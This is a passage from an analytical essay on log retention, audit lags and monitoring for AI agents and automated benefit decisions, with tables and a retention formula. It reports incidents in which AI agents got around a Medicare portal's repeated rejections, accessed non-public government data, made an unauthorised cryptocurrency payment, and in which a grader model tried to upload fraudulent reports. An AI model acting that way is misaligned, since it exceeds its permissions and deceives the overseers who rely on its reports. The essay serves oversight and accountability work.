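The next table shows what would have remained of logs from 19 June under three hypothetical retention periods.

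| Logs kept for | On 12 August | On 10 September | On 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Gone since 19 July | Gone | Gone |
| 90 days | 36 days left | 7 days left | Gone since 17 September |
| 180 days | 126 days left | 97 days left | 83 days left |

If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have had nothing to search in its August review. If Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, staff who confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September would have had two days to save them. If it had kept them for 60 days, it would still have had them when OpenAI documented the incident, but would have lost them before OpenAI's email arrived. A company that needs time to check its findings can avoid this by asking the other organisation to preserve its logs first and sending the details later.

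OpenAI evidently kept some records for longer than any of these periods. Kwon said in October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025, so some records were ten or eleven months old. It is unclear how long OpenAI normally keeps them, or how long Services Australia keeps its logs.

OpenAI later found another incident in the same review, and this one had gone undetected for longer. In June, its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and historical non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The lag was between 91 and 120 days, depending on the day in June, so logs of the access would already have been deleted if they were kept for only 90 days.

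TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that Kwon said new safeguards, including real-time monitoring, allowed OpenAI to notify the state within 48 hours. But the 48 hours started when OpenAI discovered the access, about three or four months after it happened.

### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The companies that provide these systems (Article 19) and the organisations that use them (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A postponement in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August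 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the two Australian incidents, but it is short for benefit decisions. If the time taken to discover errors follows the exponential model and averages six months, 37% of errors will still be undiscovered when the logs expire. A German claimant can generally recover at least four years of arrears, so an authority that kept logs for only six months could leave a safety gap of three and a half years. A British agency that adopted the same minimum would have a gap of seven months for ordinary late revisions and an unlimited gap for official errors.

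The retention period for logs must suit the system's purpose, which arguably obliges a benefit authority to keep them for longer than the six-month minimum.

The Act also leaves out some automated decisions. A program that only applies rules written by people probably doesn't count as an AI system, so the software that ignored Anna's rent might fall outside the Act. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mainly requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it generally doesn't list the facts about each person that a log must contain. An authority could therefore comply and still be unable to show which rent figure its system had used.

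### Zero retention and retired models

An agency that uses an outside company's model may have no provider logs to fall back on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement for eligible customers of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. OpenAI does not retain these customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. This protects confidential files, but the customer has to keep its own copy. Otherwise, the prompts and responses behind a decision will be unavailable for review from the day the decision is made.

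Zero retention also makes it harder for a provider to notice problems that appear only across several interactions, such as an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing to address this. Automated checks examine related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only limited information about an alert, such as its category and severity, so the customer would still need its own readable records to investigate.

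Providers may keep other customers' data longer. Consumer versions of ChatGPT do not qualify for zero retention, as Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. OpenAI says some recent deployments of advanced models have required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring. But a provider keeps such data for its own purposes, so an agency should not assume it can retrieve the data two years later to answer an appeal.

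The model can also become unavailable. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its API in July, less than five months later. Providers usually keep full releases available longer than previews. But if an agency had used this preview to make decisions, and errors took an average of six months to discover, nearly half of the errors from the first day would still have been undiscovered when OpenAI removed it.

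If the agency had saved the inputs and outputs, it could still see that the model had refused a claim. But it could not test whether the model would have accepted the same claim under a different name, because that requires running the model again. This makes unfair treatment of a group especially hard to investigate once the model is no longer available.

An agency can prepare for a model's retirement by running varied test cases while the model is still available and saving the answers, although it can't anticipate every later question. It can also choose a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can store itself. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs roughly three or four dollars a month in ordinary cloud storage. Keeping software and hardware that can still run the model is harder.

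### Slow changes and moving baselines

An agency can have complete logs and still miss a growing problem if its monitoring compares each month with the wrong baseline. Suppose it measures the error rate every month and sets an alarm for any rate more than one percentage point above the baseline. The rate starts at 2% and rises by half a point a month, reaching 8% after a year.

| Month | Error rate | Increase over the previous month | Increase over the original 2% |
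|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points (alarm) |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 12 | 8.0% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

The alarm never goes off with a moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 30 days, because each month's worse result becomes the standard for the next. If the baseline is fixed at 2%, the alarm goes off in month 3. For an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a month, the rise has caused 300 additional errors by then and 3,900 by the end of the year.

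A moving baseline detects sudden jumps, but only briefly. If the rate rose from 2% to 5% and stayed there, the alarm would go off in the first month and stop in the second.

Fixed baselines can cause false alarms, because the rate can change for harmless reasons, such as a new law that brings in claimants with more complicated circumstances. The agency could use both kinds of baseline and reset the fixed one only after someone has found and recorded the reason for the change. To do this, it must keep the old monthly figures. They take up almost no space and identify nobody, so the agency has little reason to delete them along with the detailed logs.

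The example also assumes that the agency measures the rate precisely. If it checks only 500 random cases a month, chance alone will set off the fixed alarm about one month in 20 when the true rate stays at 2%. With 5,000 cases, these false alarms almost disappear.

### Audits that stop at recent cases

Many audits look only at recent decisions, so they underestimate both the number of errors and the time it takes to find them. Suppose errors take six months to find on average, again under the exponential model, and the agency counts only errors found within a set time after the decision.

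| Errors included if found within | Share of all errors included | Average lag in the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 1.4 months |
| 6 months | 63% | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 86% | 4.1 months |
| 24 months | 98% | 5.6 months |

An agency with a six-month limit would miss more than a third of its errors and report a lag of 2.5 months. It would need to keep logs for 18 months to find 95% of errors, but would calculate from the reported lag that 7.5 months was enough. At 7.5 months, 29% of errors would still be undiscovered, and deleting the logs then would make it harder to find the older errors that could reveal the mistake.

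The same problem affects OpenAI's disclosures. The company discloses incidents under a voluntary framework that it announced in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By 16 October it had listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. For example, a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The latest listed incident happened on 6 October.

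A list published by 16 October could include an incident from 6 October only if OpenAI found it within ten days. Any incident from the same week that takes four months to find will be added later. The short lag therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had cut its usual lag from months to days, though its monitoring may well have improved. The numbers for earlier months may also grow, since OpenAI was still working back through its records and expected to find more cases.

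An agency can measure its longer lags by rechecking a random sample of two-year-old decisions each year and counting how many of the errors staff had already found. If the sample contains 50 errors and staff had found 40, about a fifth of errors go unnoticed for more than two years. Under the exponential model with a six-month average, only 2% would. The agency needs old logs for this check, but it could keep them for a small random sample of cases and delete the rest earlier.

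### A rule for retention

An agency should keep its logs long enough to find most errors and finish correcting them, and for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decisions. As a formula,

K ≥ max(D_p + R, C)

Here D_p is a high percentile of the detection lag, such as the time within which 95% of errors come to light. R is the repair time, and C is the challenge period plus any longer time during which the decision can still do harm. Under the exponential model with a mean lag of μ,

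D_p = −μ × ln(1 − p)

With a mean of six months, D_p is 18 months for 95% of errors and about 28 months for 99%. If repair takes three months and claimants have 13 months to challenge a decision, the agency should keep its logs for 21 months to meet the 95% standard. If claimants have four years, the challenge period is longer than D_p plus repair time, so the agency should keep the logs for 48 months.

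The agency should use its actual repair times, which may be much longer than its targets. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Repair times also vary, so R should be a high value rather than an average.

If a claimant lodges a challenge on the last permitted day, the agency has to exempt that person's records from deletion until the dispute is over. Where the law sets no deadline, as for official errors in the UK, the formula gives no finite retention period. The agency can then keep a smaller record of the facts, rules and payments after it deletes the full logs.

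The choice of percentile depends on what an extra month is worth. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month with a 2% error rate, and each error costs someone £300. Extending retention from 18 to 19 months would cover an average of 1.5 more errors from each month's decisions, worth about £460. At 50 kilobytes per decision, storing a month's decisions for the extra month costs about a penny. The real reason to limit retention is therefore the privacy and security risk of keeping personal data, which can be reduced by keeping less information about each decision before shortening the period for all of it.

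### What a decision record must hold

Keeping records for a long time is useless if they lack what an investigator needs. All parts of a decision's record should share one reference number, so that someone can trace the decision from the facts to the letter that announced it.

| Part | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The facts, documents and instructions available to the system, including relevant facts it did not use | Staff can see that Anna's rent was on file but missing from the calculation |
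| Model and rule version | The exact version, its settings and the rates it applied | Staff can find other decisions with the same fault |
| Output | The result the system produced at the time | A language model may give a different answer if someone runs it again |
| Action | Every payment, message and change, including any change made by staff | The action may differ from the output, for example because a payment failed |
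| Notice | The exact text and the date it went out | The date may start a deadline, and the text shows what the person could have known |

For an agent, the inputs also include whatever it read during the task, and the action includes each use of a tool. Something other than the agent should keep a record that the agent cannot change. In the most recent incident in OpenAI's disclosures, for example, a model that the company used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

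Different people need different parts of the record. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that auditors need details such as permissions and policy versions. Someone affected by an agent's action may need only a description of the action, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. Dora, whose address the shop's agent changed by mistake, could do more with a reference number and a contact address than with a complete technical log.

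Published descriptions of agents pay much more attention to logging than to correcting mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, but ways to recover from a mistake in only two and ways to challenge an action in only one. They chose sources with a lot of technical detail, so the sample is not representative. Companies may also have procedures they don't publish, but outsiders can't use procedures they don't know about.

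### Searching old logs and detecting errors as they happen

Searching old records can cost far more than storing them. OpenAI had 50 petabytes (about 50 million gigabytes) to review and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. That is about $15 million a month, at least ten times the $1 million to $1.5 million it would cost to store that much data at two or three cents per gigabyte per month.

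Some of this cost arises because nobody planned for the search. If a company keeps a searchable index of the outside websites, passwords and payment accounts its agents use, staff can answer many questions without reprocessing every full record. They would still need to check records to find out whether an action was authorised, but there would be fewer to check.

OpenAI uses AI to sift through the data because no team of people could read it all. The review covers billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age, so even rare false alarms are a problem. If a program wrongly flagged one harmless run in a million, every billion runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and checking them at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours. Such a program can also miss incidents. When one of OpenAI's agents downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission, an automated grader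 did not consistently mark its responses as wrong, Forlini reports.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret for the same reasons. According to TVN24, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that his company had checked hundreds of millions of records for similar breaches of Australian government services and found none. This is some evidence that no such breach occurred, but the search could find only breaches that the checks could recognise in records that still existed.

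Real-time detection avoids much of the delay. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines it as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anything unusual, and stops the agent or alerts a person. Partnership on AI warns that this can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm people with alerts. It recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when nobody can reverse an action, and when an agent has wide access to tools and memory.

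The Medicare portal repeatedly rejected the agent's requests before it got around the restrictions. A monitor that paused any agent after several rejections might have stopped it in June, even if no one had foreseen this incident. OpenAI has since blocked its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

But real-time monitoring can only catch what its designers already know how to recognise. OpenAI found the June incidents by searching old records after it had learned from the attack on Hugging Face what to look for. A benefit agency is in a similar position when a court rejects its reading of a rule. Monitoring based on that reading could not have flagged the error before the ruling, so the agency has to search decisions it made years earlier to find the people affected.
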